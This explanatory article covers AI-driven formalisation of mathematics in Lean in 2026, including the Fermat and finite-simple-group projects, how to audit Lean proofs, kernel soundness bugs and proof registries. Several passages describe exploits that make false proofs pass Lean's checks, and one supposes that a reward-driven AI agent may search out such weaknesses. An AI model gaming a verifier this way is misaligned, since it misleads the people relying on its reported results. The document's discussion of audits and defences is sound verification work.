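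The AI system then proves the lemmas. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from the University of Washington's programming languages group (UW PLSE), describes an agent formalising a paper about rounding a number twice. (Rounding 1.49 to one decimal place gives 1.5, which then rounds to 2, but the nearest whole number to 1.49 is 1.) The user reviewed the agent's to-do list and told it to go step by step. The agent first copied the paper's definitions, labelling one with the section it came from, and then moved on to basic lemmas. It tended to write a whole proof, mistakes included, then compile it and fix the reported errors one at a time.

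Many of these repairs have nothing to do with mathematics. In one of Anthropic's projects, Lean repeatedly reported an "ambiguous term" because mathlib uses the name Gamma both for a function and for a family of groups. The agent fixed this by writing out the full name.

When every lemma has a proof, the whole project has to compile with no `sorry` left. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that he runs AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because such code could in theory delete his files. Large projects may also need more memory than a mathematician's computer has.

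Finally, somebody should clean up the code by removing duplicates, renaming lemmas, adding comments and using results that the library already has. For example, mathlib contains the theorem about odd numbers, so the five-line proof above can shrink to `hm.add_odd hn`. Many AI projects skip this step, which leaves the proofs correct but the code hard to reuse.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question soon exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year closing it, working with Richard Taylor towards the end. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes day by day how a team of Claude agents formalised a simplified version of the proof in eleven days in August 2026.

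The proof assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction. It uses the solution to build an elliptic curve, a kind of curve defined by a cubic equation. A theorem by Barry Mazur shows that an algebraic object attached to this curve cannot split into simpler pieces. Wiles and Taylor's argument then shows that the curve matches a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Finally, a theorem by Kenneth Ribet implies that there is another modular form of a kind that doesn't exist, which is the contradiction. Each of these theorems needed its own tree of lemmas, and dozens of agents worked on them at the same time.

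The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas. It runs to 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of mathlib. The agents generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

The small team at Anthropic wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and afterwards only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. But the agents built on a lot of human work. They followed a published account of the proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, relied on mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects, one of them Buzzard's.

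According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, which people and agents can work through in parallel. Each statement has a plain-language description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

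Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, though, a false lemma passed review, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, an agent found that part of a different lemma was false. It had approved the lemma after cancelling a factor where cancelling isn't valid. (On a 12-hour clock, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2, so 2x = 2y doesn't imply x = y.)

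The agents overestimated how long the work would take. On the fifth morning they planned one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. Five days later, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes.

Prove2Me checks each proof separately, assuming the lemmas it uses are true, so in principle two lemmas could depend on each other and both appear proved. Anthropic therefore recompiled everything outside the platform and then built it as a single project, which confirmed that the proof was complete.

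Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem by a more modern route, and in the current phase he aims only to reduce it to results known by the late 1980s. After looking at Claude's proof, he told Anthropic that AI formalisations are now "robust enough to be built upon", since the later parts of this one rest on earlier parts that AI also wrote. In Xena's *FLT* (2026) he congratulates the company on completing the last item in a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalisation can now do.

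### The classification of finite simple groups

Two months later, the company Axiom Math formalised a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification says that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

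In November 2024, a contributor to the Lean community's Zulip forum suggested the classification as a standard challenge for AI (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2024). The contributor thought it would be hopeless for people because of its length, but easier for a machine than Fermat's Last Theorem because its arguments need much less advanced mathematics.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the project took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. One step in this proof, the odd order theorem, took people six years to formalise. Axiom used more staff than Anthropic had. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and says that the team gave the agents a blueprint to start from. Dozens of agents did the work under the team's direction.

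The agents also found mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key result in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Axiom's proof of the classification takes a different route.

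This is strong evidence that formalisation can find errors that specialists have missed, since mathematicians had accepted the classification for decades. None of the errors made the classification false, which also supports the specialists' judgement. However, the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, and Xena had not come across anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

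### Sphere packing, unit distances and research papers

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal balls in eight dimensions fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. A team was already formalising her proof when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI formalisation in February 2026. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls this an attempt to hijack the project and says that it contributed nothing to mathematics beyond showing what the technology could do. The original team wanted code that others could use, but soon found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than starting again. It discarded that code and rewrote the proof, still with plenty of help from AI. In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, a set of slides, the project's leader Hariharan (2026) treats turning a verified proof into library code as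 a separate task, which he calls canonising it.

*Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) lists OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture among the AI results that have Lean proofs. The Lean version was complete by 26 June 2026, about a month after the announcement. The formalisation probably changed few minds, because specialists had already checked the argument.

Individual mathematicians can now use LLMs to formalise their own papers. Taylor, who had little programming experience, took a Lean course in autumn 2025. In February 2026 a colleague suggested formalising papers with LLMs, and within a month they had formalised two of their joint papers. More than a dozen people in Taylor's research community have since done the same. In his introduction to Taylor's account, Buzzard writes that he would probably not have believed it in 2024.

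| Result | Time | Lines of Lean | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | 13 million | Stated the theorem, commented on priorities |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | 43.1 million | 31 contributors; staff directed the agents |
| Partial regularity for the equations of fluid flow | 48 hours | 414,000 | Armstrong and collaborators |
| Two further regularity theorems for the same equations | 48 hours | 208,000 | Armstrong and collaborators |
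| Armstrong's 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol | 36 hours | 270,000 | Armstrong and collaborators |

Formalising the classification took about 2,900 lines of Lean per page of the original, and formalising Armstrong's paper with Vicol took about 1,900. At those rates, a 40-page paper would need about 75,000 to 115,000 lines, though the number depends heavily on how much of the background is already in mathlib.

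### What happened when people formalised proofs with and without AI

Collins and colleagues, whose survey of attitudes to formalisation appears above, also ran a controlled experiment. Their seven participants were mostly postgraduate or postdoctoral researchers, and all knew at least basic Lean. Each had to formalise the statements and written proofs of six problems, ranging from simple number theory to topology. They did three unaided and three with any tools they liked.

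Access to tools raised the chance of a correct formalisation by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). It had no clear effect on speed. People took about seven minutes longer on average with tools, but the interval runs from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower. Nobody solved the hardest problem.

Five of the seven participants wrote most of the Lean themselves and used AI only to complete lines or find lemmas in the library. Another, who had limited experience of Lean and mathematics, left nearly everything to AI and got one problem out of six right. The last used one tool to suggest lemmas, another to fill in routine parts and a third to rewrite code in a different style. One participant preferred to start names and definitions by hand to control the "shape and feel" of a project.

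This matches the earlier survey, where most respondents wanted to keep control of the strategy. Only a third of those who wanted AI in the formalisation process wanted it to do all the work. The main complaint, made by 73% of the respondents who used AI at least sometimes, was that it was unreliable.

The experiment took place before agents such as Claude Code and Codex became popular, and participants had to copy text between tools by hand, so its result on speed is weak evidence about current systems. The wish for control may persist as the tools improve, because it doesn't depend only on how well they work.

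### Why AI-written code seldom enters mathlib

Anthropic asked Claude to compare its Fermat proof with Buzzard's project and say what would keep it out of mathlib. According to the answer, which Anthropic published, mathlib's rules as of mid-2026 require contributors to disclose any use of LLMs and state that it is "essential that you understand all the content written by an AI". Reading the Fermat proof at 1,000 lines a day would take more than 35 years, so nobody could honestly submit the whole thing.

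Claude's proof also breaks many of Mathlib's style rules. Mathlib limits files to 1,500 lines, with two exceptions, but more than 900 files in the Fermat proof are longer. Mathlib also requires an explanatory comment on every definition and major theorem. The agents' comments mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping, and Anthropic removed them before releasing the code.

Other problems are harder to fix. The agents proved each theorem in isolation, so about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The major theorems are also narrower than their names suggest, since the agents proved only the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Mathlib is meant to contain the general statement, proved once. For example, its version of the theorem about odd numbers covers any system, including the integers,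 whose addition and multiplication obey a few basic laws.

Code like this is hard to maintain. Lean and mathlib change constantly, and updating the Fermat proof to newer versions of both meant changing 26% of its proof files, most of which needed individual repairs. Compiling the proof from scratch takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. Mathlib's reviewers could not take on much of this code, because more than 2,600 proposed changes were already waiting. The contribution page suggests that projects in a hurry keep their own separate repository. Claude suggested that people write the missing parts of the library themselves, using Claude's files as a worked reference.

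Avigad and colleagues think that a poor formalisation of a known result is worse than none. They fear that a rush to formalise everything would cost millions of dollars, produce libraries that nobody uses and discourage better work. But they want nearly all of mathematics formalised eventually, so Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, summarises their position as a "yes" with conditions. Asher wants to start at once, because autoformalisation already works at scale.

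The sphere-packing project partly supports both sides. The team was able to replace the bad code with AI's help, so a poor formalisation need not be permanent. But the team had to redo the work, and the first version saved them little or no work the second time.

AI-written Lean code may be reusable if it is better organised. In November 2026 Axiom released a formalisation of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the 16 million lines of code as a library whose definitions and theorems other proofs can import, with labels that link each Lean result to the original text. The Stacks Project was unusually well suited to formalisation because its editors already required every theorem to have a proof and every step to cite the results it uses. It is too early to tell how many people will build on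 the Lean version.

### When formalising is worth the effort

Formalising a proof is most useful when there is real doubt about it and no easier way to resolve that doubt. One example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Avigad and colleagues describe the written proof as mostly incomprehensible, but there seems to be little doubt that the result is correct, largely because of the Lean version. The correctness of Fermat's Last Theorem was never seriously in question, so Avigad and colleagues think the AI's code for it probably has little lasting value.

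Formalisation is also useful for long papers. Taylor says that a typical paper of over 100 pages on partial differential equations has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. He formalises parts as "checkpoints" along the way, which lets him take bigger risks in the rest of the argument.

It can make sense to formalise only the riskiest lemmas. Suppose a paper has 40 lemmas, of which five are difficult and have a 5% chance each of being wrong, while the other 35 have a 0.5% chance. If the errors are independent, the chance that the paper contains at least one is

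1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.995³⁵ ≈ 35%

Formalising the five difficult lemmas, an eighth of the total, more than halves this risk, to 1 − 0.995³⁵ or about 16%, if they are stated correctly in Lean.

Formalising a proof now takes people little time if mathlib already has the necessary definitions. Taylor found that ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that an LLM had formalised his papers correctly. He had access to a leading model, but large computing budgets aren't always necessary. In a small experiment, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem using three personal Claude subscriptions. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. If mathlib lacks the definitions, somebody has to write and check them, which can take longer than reading the original proof.

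The purpose of a formalisation also determines how much to clean up the code. An author who only wants to check a paper can leave the code untidy, publish it in a separate repository and record which versions of Lean and mathlib it needs. An author who wants others to build on the code should settle the definitions and general statements with people who know mathlib before any agent starts work, because the sphere-packing team found it hard to improve the code afterwards.

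Mathematicians who leave formalisation to AI also miss the understanding that comes from doing it themselves. Taylor thinks that formalising a theorem by hand to mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the author has to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it.

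## Checking what a Lean proof has shown

If a Lean project compiles without errors or missing proofs, its theorem follows from the axioms it uses, as long as the kernel has no bug. This guarantee covers only the formal theorem. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition that Lean checked, the theorem stated in the audited paper, and the achievement that its authors advertise. An auditor has to compare all three.

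The statement proved in Lean can differ a lot from the result a paper describes. OpenAI's October release includes a counterexample to a conjecture of Kaplansky. It consists of a group and two elements a and b of an algebra built from that group, such that ab = 1 but ba ≠ 1. By a theorem of Elek and Szabó, such a group is also non-sofic, meaning that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it well. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, the Lean statement does not include non-soficity. Anyone who uses the group's non-soficity is therefore relying on Elek and Szabó's paper as well as on Lean.

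Similarly, Lean has checked only part of the work in OpenAI's papers of 4 December 2026 on four-dimensional spheres. An exotic four-sphere has the topology of the ordinary one but a different smooth structure, and a single example refutes the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean has accepted a proof that one exists, but the papers claim infinitely many, as GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers also give two separate proofs that the conjecture is false, and Morrison notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that only one of these has a Lean version.

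### Two small faults

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. This can change the meaning of an ordinary equation. The square root of 2 is irrational, which means that no positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² = 2y². Someone might write the equation as x² − 2y² = 0 and get this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sqrt_two_refuted :
    ∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x ^ 2 - 2 * y ^ 2 = 0 :=
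  ⟨1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof uses x = 1 and y = 1, and Lean accepts it because subtraction on natural numbers gives 1 − 2 = 0. The equation therefore only means that x² is at most 2y². Writing `(x : ℤ) ^ 2 - 2 * (y : ℤ) ^ 2 = 0` makes Lean subtract integers, and then no positive solution exists. The mistake is obvious here because the right answer is well known, but it would be harder to notice in an open problem.

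The other fault is a set of hypotheses that contradict one another:

```lean
theorem empty_claim (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n % 2 = 1) (h₂ : n % 4 = 2) :
    n = n + 1 := by
  omega
```

The symbol `%` gives the remainder after division, so h₁ requires n to be odd and h₂ requires it to be even. No such n exists, so any claim about all such n is true. The tactic `omega`, which handles arithmetic with whole numbers, finds the contradiction and finishes the proof.

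An auditor can catch this by asking for one object that satisfies every hypothesis. If the author had meant remainder 3, this line would confirm that the theorem applies to something:

```lean
example : ∃ n : ℕ, n % 2 = 1 ∧ n % 4 = 3 := ⟨3, by norm_num⟩
```

If the remainder is 2, the same line has no proof. In a research project, the contradiction is usually harder to see because the hypotheses may be spread across several definitions in different files.

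### The audit in order

An auditor starts with the main statement, which ends at the `:=`, and compares each hypothesis and the conclusion with the paper. The auditor can also give only the Lean statement and its definitions to an LLM in a fresh session, ask for a plain-English translation, and compare that with the paper. If the LLM sees the paper first, it may describe the intended theorem instead of the one written in Lean.

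Some authors do part of this work for their readers. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its results to the Lean theorems that prove them. The main theorem appears in Lean "as stated", but Theorem B has a different form, which the authors spell out. One formal definition requires every vertex of a graph to have at least 7 edges, while the paper requires 5. The authors explain that this makes no difference because all the random graphs they use have more.

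The auditor then checks the definitions. The command `#print` shows how Lean defines a term, and the auditor runs it on each unfamiliar term until only mathlib's definitions are left. Those can contain mistakes too, but many people have used them. A project's own definitions need the most attention because they may not match their names. For example, a project could define its own `Odd` to mean "equal to 2k for some k". The theorem about the sum of two odd numbers would look the same and still have a proof, but it would be about even numbers.

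The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, lists the axioms that the proof uses. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any non-empty type.
- `Quot.sound`: when objects are grouped into classes, related objects give the same class.

Any other axiom needs an explanation. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and explained them in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The code asked for a one-character slice of a text at an extremely distant position. The slice is empty by Lean's logical definition, but the compiled version of the same function returned the whole text. The code used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a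 contradiction from which any statement follows.

The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records this assumption as an additional axiom, and `#print axioms` therefore listed four axioms instead of three. Lean's developers fixed the function within five days.

The same list reveals missing proofs, because a theorem that depends on a `sorry` shows an axiom called `sorryAx`. Checking the list is more reliable than searching the files for the word, since some files contain `sorry` on purpose, as explained below. The command covers only the theorem named, so the auditor should run it on every result the paper claims. It also doesn't list the theorem's hypotheses. *Expanders prevent Property (H)* (2026) uses a published theorem by Osajda for one corollary and includes it in the Lean statement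 as an explicit hypothesis. This is a legitimate shortcut, and the paper discloses it. But if somebody misquoted such a theorem and the misquoted version were false, the corollary would be as empty as the claim about n above.

The auditor then tests the definitions on known examples. One definition that needs testing is that of Kazhdan's property (T), which matters for the Connes dispute described below. A group has this property if there are a finite set S of its elements and a number ε > 0 that meet the following condition. Whenever the group acts on a Hilbert space by length-preserving linear maps, and every element of S moves the same non-zero vector v by less than ε times the length of v, some non-zero vector is fixed by the whole group.

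Suppose a Lean version left out the last "non-zero". Then every group would have property (T), because these maps all fix the zero vector. Testing the definition on the integers would reveal the mistake, since they don't have the property. Let the integer n rotate the plane by n times a tiny angle. For any S and ε, we can choose the angle small enough that the elements of S hardly move any vector, yet the rotation for n = 1 fixes only zero. If Lean accepts a proof that the integers have property (T), the definition is wrong. Nethermind's *Formally verifying the security properties of Intmax2* recommends the same kind of test for software. Nethermind's engineers try to prove the properties that a definition ought to have, and revise the definition if they can't.

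The last step is to check the proof again with other software, because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious file could interfere with the checking. In the Lean community's chat archive, Jason Rute recommends lean4checker and SafeVerify in addition to `#print axioms`. The first runs the finished proofs through the kernel again. SafeVerify compares the full project with a short file that holds only the definitions and the statements. If the two match, a person needs to read only the short file. A newer tool, Comparator, does a similar job.

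| Check | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| `#print axioms` | Missing proofs, extra axioms, trust in compiled code | False hypotheses, wrong definitions, a file that tampers with Lean |
| SafeVerify or Comparator | A proof of a different statement from the one in the short file | Mistakes in the short file, some kernel bugs |
| A second kernel | Bugs that only one kernel has | A proof that exploits a bug in each |
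| Reading and testing | Wrong definitions, contradictory hypotheses | Anything the reader overlooks |

The Lean proof that refutes Erdős's unit-distance conjecture has been through most of these checks. Its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows that the theorem uses only the three standard axioms. Morrison also wrote a separate statement of the theorem that uses only mathlib, and Comparator confirmed that the project proves it.

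### How often the formal statement is wrong

The counts for research mathematics are small. For example, two of the eight *h1* targets were wrong statements, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. In October 2025 a participant in the Lean community's chat reported a formal statement that was wrong "for a subtle reason". Other people had presumably read the statement without noticing the error.

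Even a reliable overall rate would be misleading, because AI systems prove faulty statements more often than faithful ones. A mistake sometimes makes a statement false, but it often makes an open problem easy. Suppose that a collection has 1,000 formal statements of open problems and that 50 of them contain a mistake that makes them easy. If an AI system proves 80% of the faulty statements and 3% of the faithful ones, it produces

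50 × 0.8 + 950 × 0.03 = 40 + 28.5 = 68.5 proofs

and about 58% of them are proofs of the wrong statement, although only 5% of the collection was faulty. Most of the technically correct answers in the Gemini study of Erdős problems went wrong in this way. A surprisingly easy proof of an open problem is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

Rute suggests that people agree on formal statements of well-known open problems in advance, so that everybody works from the same ones. In another discussion in the Lean community's archive, he adds that an agreed statement may still be wrong. But more people at least read such a statement, and nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit a proof.

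### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

In August 2026 people argued publicly about whether a Lean proof proved what its authors claimed. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results, including a disproof of a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that a model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalised them in Lean. If the model misunderstood a definition, the same mistake could appear in both the paper and the Lean code.

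The conjecture is about how much of a group can be recovered from its algebra. Every group G has a group von Neumann algebra, L(G), made of operators on a Hilbert space. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the two groups with four elements are the numbers 0 to 3, added modulo 4, and the pairs of binary digits, added without carrying. Both give the algebra of lists of four complex numbers, which add and multiply entry by entry. But the groups are different, because adding any element to itself gives zero in the second group but not in the first, where 1 + 1 = 2.

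Connes conjectured that this can't happen if G has property (T) and is also ICC, meaning that G is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains how OpenAI's counterexample works. It uses groups D ⋊ H, which combine a commutative group D with a group H that acts on it. For these groups,

L(D ⋊ H) ≅ L^∞(D̂) ⋊ H

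where D̂ is a probability space attached to D. The right side depends on how H moves the points of that space, and not on how D adds. OpenAI kept H the same and changed the addition in D by introducing carries, much as in the example with four elements. One of the resulting groups contains elements of order four and the other doesn't, so the groups differ while their algebras agree.

J. L. Nielsen then published a paper arguing that the disproof was invalid. On 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026) posted part of its abstract on the social network Mastodon. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and reported "two independent paths to failure". Nielsen also formalised both objections in Lean, without errors or placeholders, and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

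Two Lean projects now had opposite conclusions, and both could compile because each proves only its own formal statements. Nielsen's code therefore needs the same audit as OpenAI's. Readers would have to check that his formal objections concern the definitions OpenAI used, and that those definitions differ materially from the standard ones.

But the conjecture is false even if Nielsen's objections are right. Zhou had independently found a different counterexample with GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools, and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's two groups use the same D and H and differ only in how H acts on D. Zhou checked the argument, used Lean for selected parts, and thanks several specialists for comments, including one who read the manuscript carefully. Nielsen's claim that the conjecture remained open was therefore already wrong when the abstract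 circulated in September.

OpenAI's construction has held up too, though fewer people have checked it. Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results. Only one covers the Connes chapter, and it found the construction sound, with problems mainly in notation and exposition. The online encyclopedia MathWorld lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI (Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*), though the entry isn't a check of the proof.

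OpenAI also claims that there are infinitely many different groups with the same algebra, which would answer a further question asked by the mathematician Sorin Popa. Zhou's pair of groups doesn't confirm this, so it still depends on OpenAI's proof and on whether its Lean definitions are right.

Critics of AI proofs also make mistakes. In an early review of another of the ten results, on quantum games, the reviewers reported an error and could even have supported the claim with a counterexample. They had used text extracted automatically from a PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of losing into the probability of winning. They withdrew the criticism once they looked at the typeset formula.

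### The kernel bug of July 2026

The guarantee also depends on the kernel, and in summer 2026 people found several bugs in it, mostly with the help of AI. Lean's release notes of 22 July (2026) list a fix for one that Patrick Hulin found using GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect Comparator, and it was fairly harmless because exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways.

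The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. The file contained no placeholders and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, the statement that is never true, and reported it as bug #14576. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in a postmortem that his team pushed a fix within an hour (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

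The bug concerned inductive types, which Lean defines by listing the ways to build their elements. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. A nested inductive type appears inside another type in its own definition, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. A phantom parameter is a parameter of a type that has no effect on the type's contents. When a definition combined nesting with a phantom parameter, the kernel skipped part of its type checking, so a proof could include an expression that the kernel should have rejected.

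Comparator didn't protect users this time, because it relies on the same kernel. An independent kernel called nanoda didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes the false Collatz proof passing both programs, and adds that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs. Two checkers therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against a person or an AI system that searches for a weakness in each.

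Mathematicians are unlikely to trigger a bug like this by accident, since it takes an odd definition that ordinary mathematics doesn't need. An AI agent that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof may be more likely to find one. Rerunning a project with a repaired kernel removes the doubt about this particular bug. OpenAI's code for the ten results, for instance, specified Lean 4.32.0, which came out before both fixes. Anyone who relies on those proofs should rerun them with a version that includes both fixes, though the use of an older version isn't evidence that the proofs exploit a bug.

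Lean's developers have responded by looking for more weaknesses. The release notes for version 4.34.0, of 14 September, list three more soundness problems that AI testing had exposed, all now fixed, along with extra defensive checks. The developers also plan to pay for more independent kernels. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page, one experimental kernel rejects all 49 invalid proofs in a test set and accepts 100 of 102 valid ones. The first figure matters more, because rejecting a valid proof only wastes time. But the kernel is a modified copy of nanoda and may share its undiscovered bugs, so a kernel written from scratch is a better second check.

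### What registries check

Readers who don't know Lean can't easily check a project themselves, so several registries now collect projects and run some of the checks. Tao announced one of them in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new. He lists three things to establish about a project: the proofs pass Lean's checks, they use no extra axioms, and the formal statements match the claims made for them. Hacker News quotes his comparison of Palomar with a preprint server. Palomar records a fixed version of each project, so the authors can't change the code afterwards without registering a new version.

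Palomar's template separates theorem statements from their proofs. A short file, `Challenge.lean`, contains the advertised theorems with a deliberate `sorry` in place of each proof. The project's description of the template on Palomar calls this file the part "a reader audits". `Solution.lean` contains or links to the proofs, and Comparator checks that they prove exactly the statements in `Challenge.lean`. Authors also have to fill in a form about how they used automation and whether anyone has reviewed the work. According to Reservoir, the template's default answers are deliberately invalid, so nobody can submit them by accident.

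Registration doesn't mean that a specialist has compared the formal statement with the paper. One package prepared for Palomar is described on Reservoir as written and audited by AI agents, with no claim of outside human review. This disclosure is honest and lets readers see how much checking remains.

The Lean Pool registry accepts only finished projects and keeps them working as Lean changes. A finished project may still depend on assumptions, as does the conditional formalisation of Zhou's counterexample in the catalogue in *Lean Pool* (2026). VibeRegistry is for AI-written projects and runs SafeVerify and Comparator on them. Its creator, gasstationmanager (*Updates*, 2026), started it partly because many authors who formalise with AI are new to Lean and may think that a proof is safe once it compiles.

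### Believing a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians disagree about what to conclude when a Lean proof passes every check but nobody has followed the argument. Many believe the result. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker form of the theorem on quantum games in 2016 and hoped to return to the full version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's proof is correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization, after all", and expects to need some time to digest it.

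Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, also believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that mathematicians come to know a theorem by trying to refute it. His example is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a line meeting a circle in three points soon sees why there isn't one. A certificate from Lean gives the conclusion without that experience. He was also troubled that people treated the problems in OpenAI's October release as solved on the day it appeared.

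A certificate is a form of authority, as Friedman says, but so is a referee's report. Mathematicians cited the classification of finite simple groups for decades although hardly anyone had read all of it, and formalising it revealed errors. If the question is only whether a theorem is true, an audited Lean proof is better evidence than the refereeing most papers get. Boldt (2026) takes a similar view in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, accepting that wrong definitions and kernel bugs leave some doubt but considering a formal proof easier to check than a long, unfamiliar written one.

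A verified proof may still not do what mathematicians want from a proof. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish a paper in that form. By this definition, 13 million unread lines of Lean are a proof, while most journal articles only describe one. Collas (2026) holds that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only what the work leaves behind. On this view, a verified proof that nobody understands can establish a fact, but the mathematical work is still to be done.

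People who share that aim still disagree about whether Lean helps. Physics World reports that the mathematician David Bessis thinks people learn very little from autoformalisation as some companies practise it, and calls the results "AI slop". François Charton, an AI researcher, sees it as a way to translate between formal and human mathematics in both directions. The agents' discovery of a wrong proof in the classification supports Charton's view, since specialists learned something from it. Bessis has a stronger case when the argument was already well understood, as with Fermat's Last Theorem.

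Outsiders can also trust an unread proof more when they need to read less to know what it proves. The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line about whole numbers, addition and powers, so a student can check it. The formal classification depends on thousands of lines of definitions that only specialists can judge.

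## Disclosing AI use and answering for the result

Disclosing AI use helps a referee check a proof, even though the proof's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. AI proofs often fail at the hardest step or in a citation, so a referee who knows that an LLM wrote Lemma 7 can check its hardest step and citations first. Disclosure also helps readers credit the right people and copy methods that worked. Societies, journals and conferences now have rules about disclosure, but these differ on what authors have to declare and in how much detail.

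### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 Johan Commelin and four colleagues ran a workshop on mechanisation and mathematical research at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. About 60 people from ten countries attended, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about basic values. Some were glad that computers might free them from the tedious parts of writing proofs, while others thought those parts might be essential to the craft. The organisers called for a statement of ethical principles that professional societies would keep up to date, and some participants began drafting one at the workshop.

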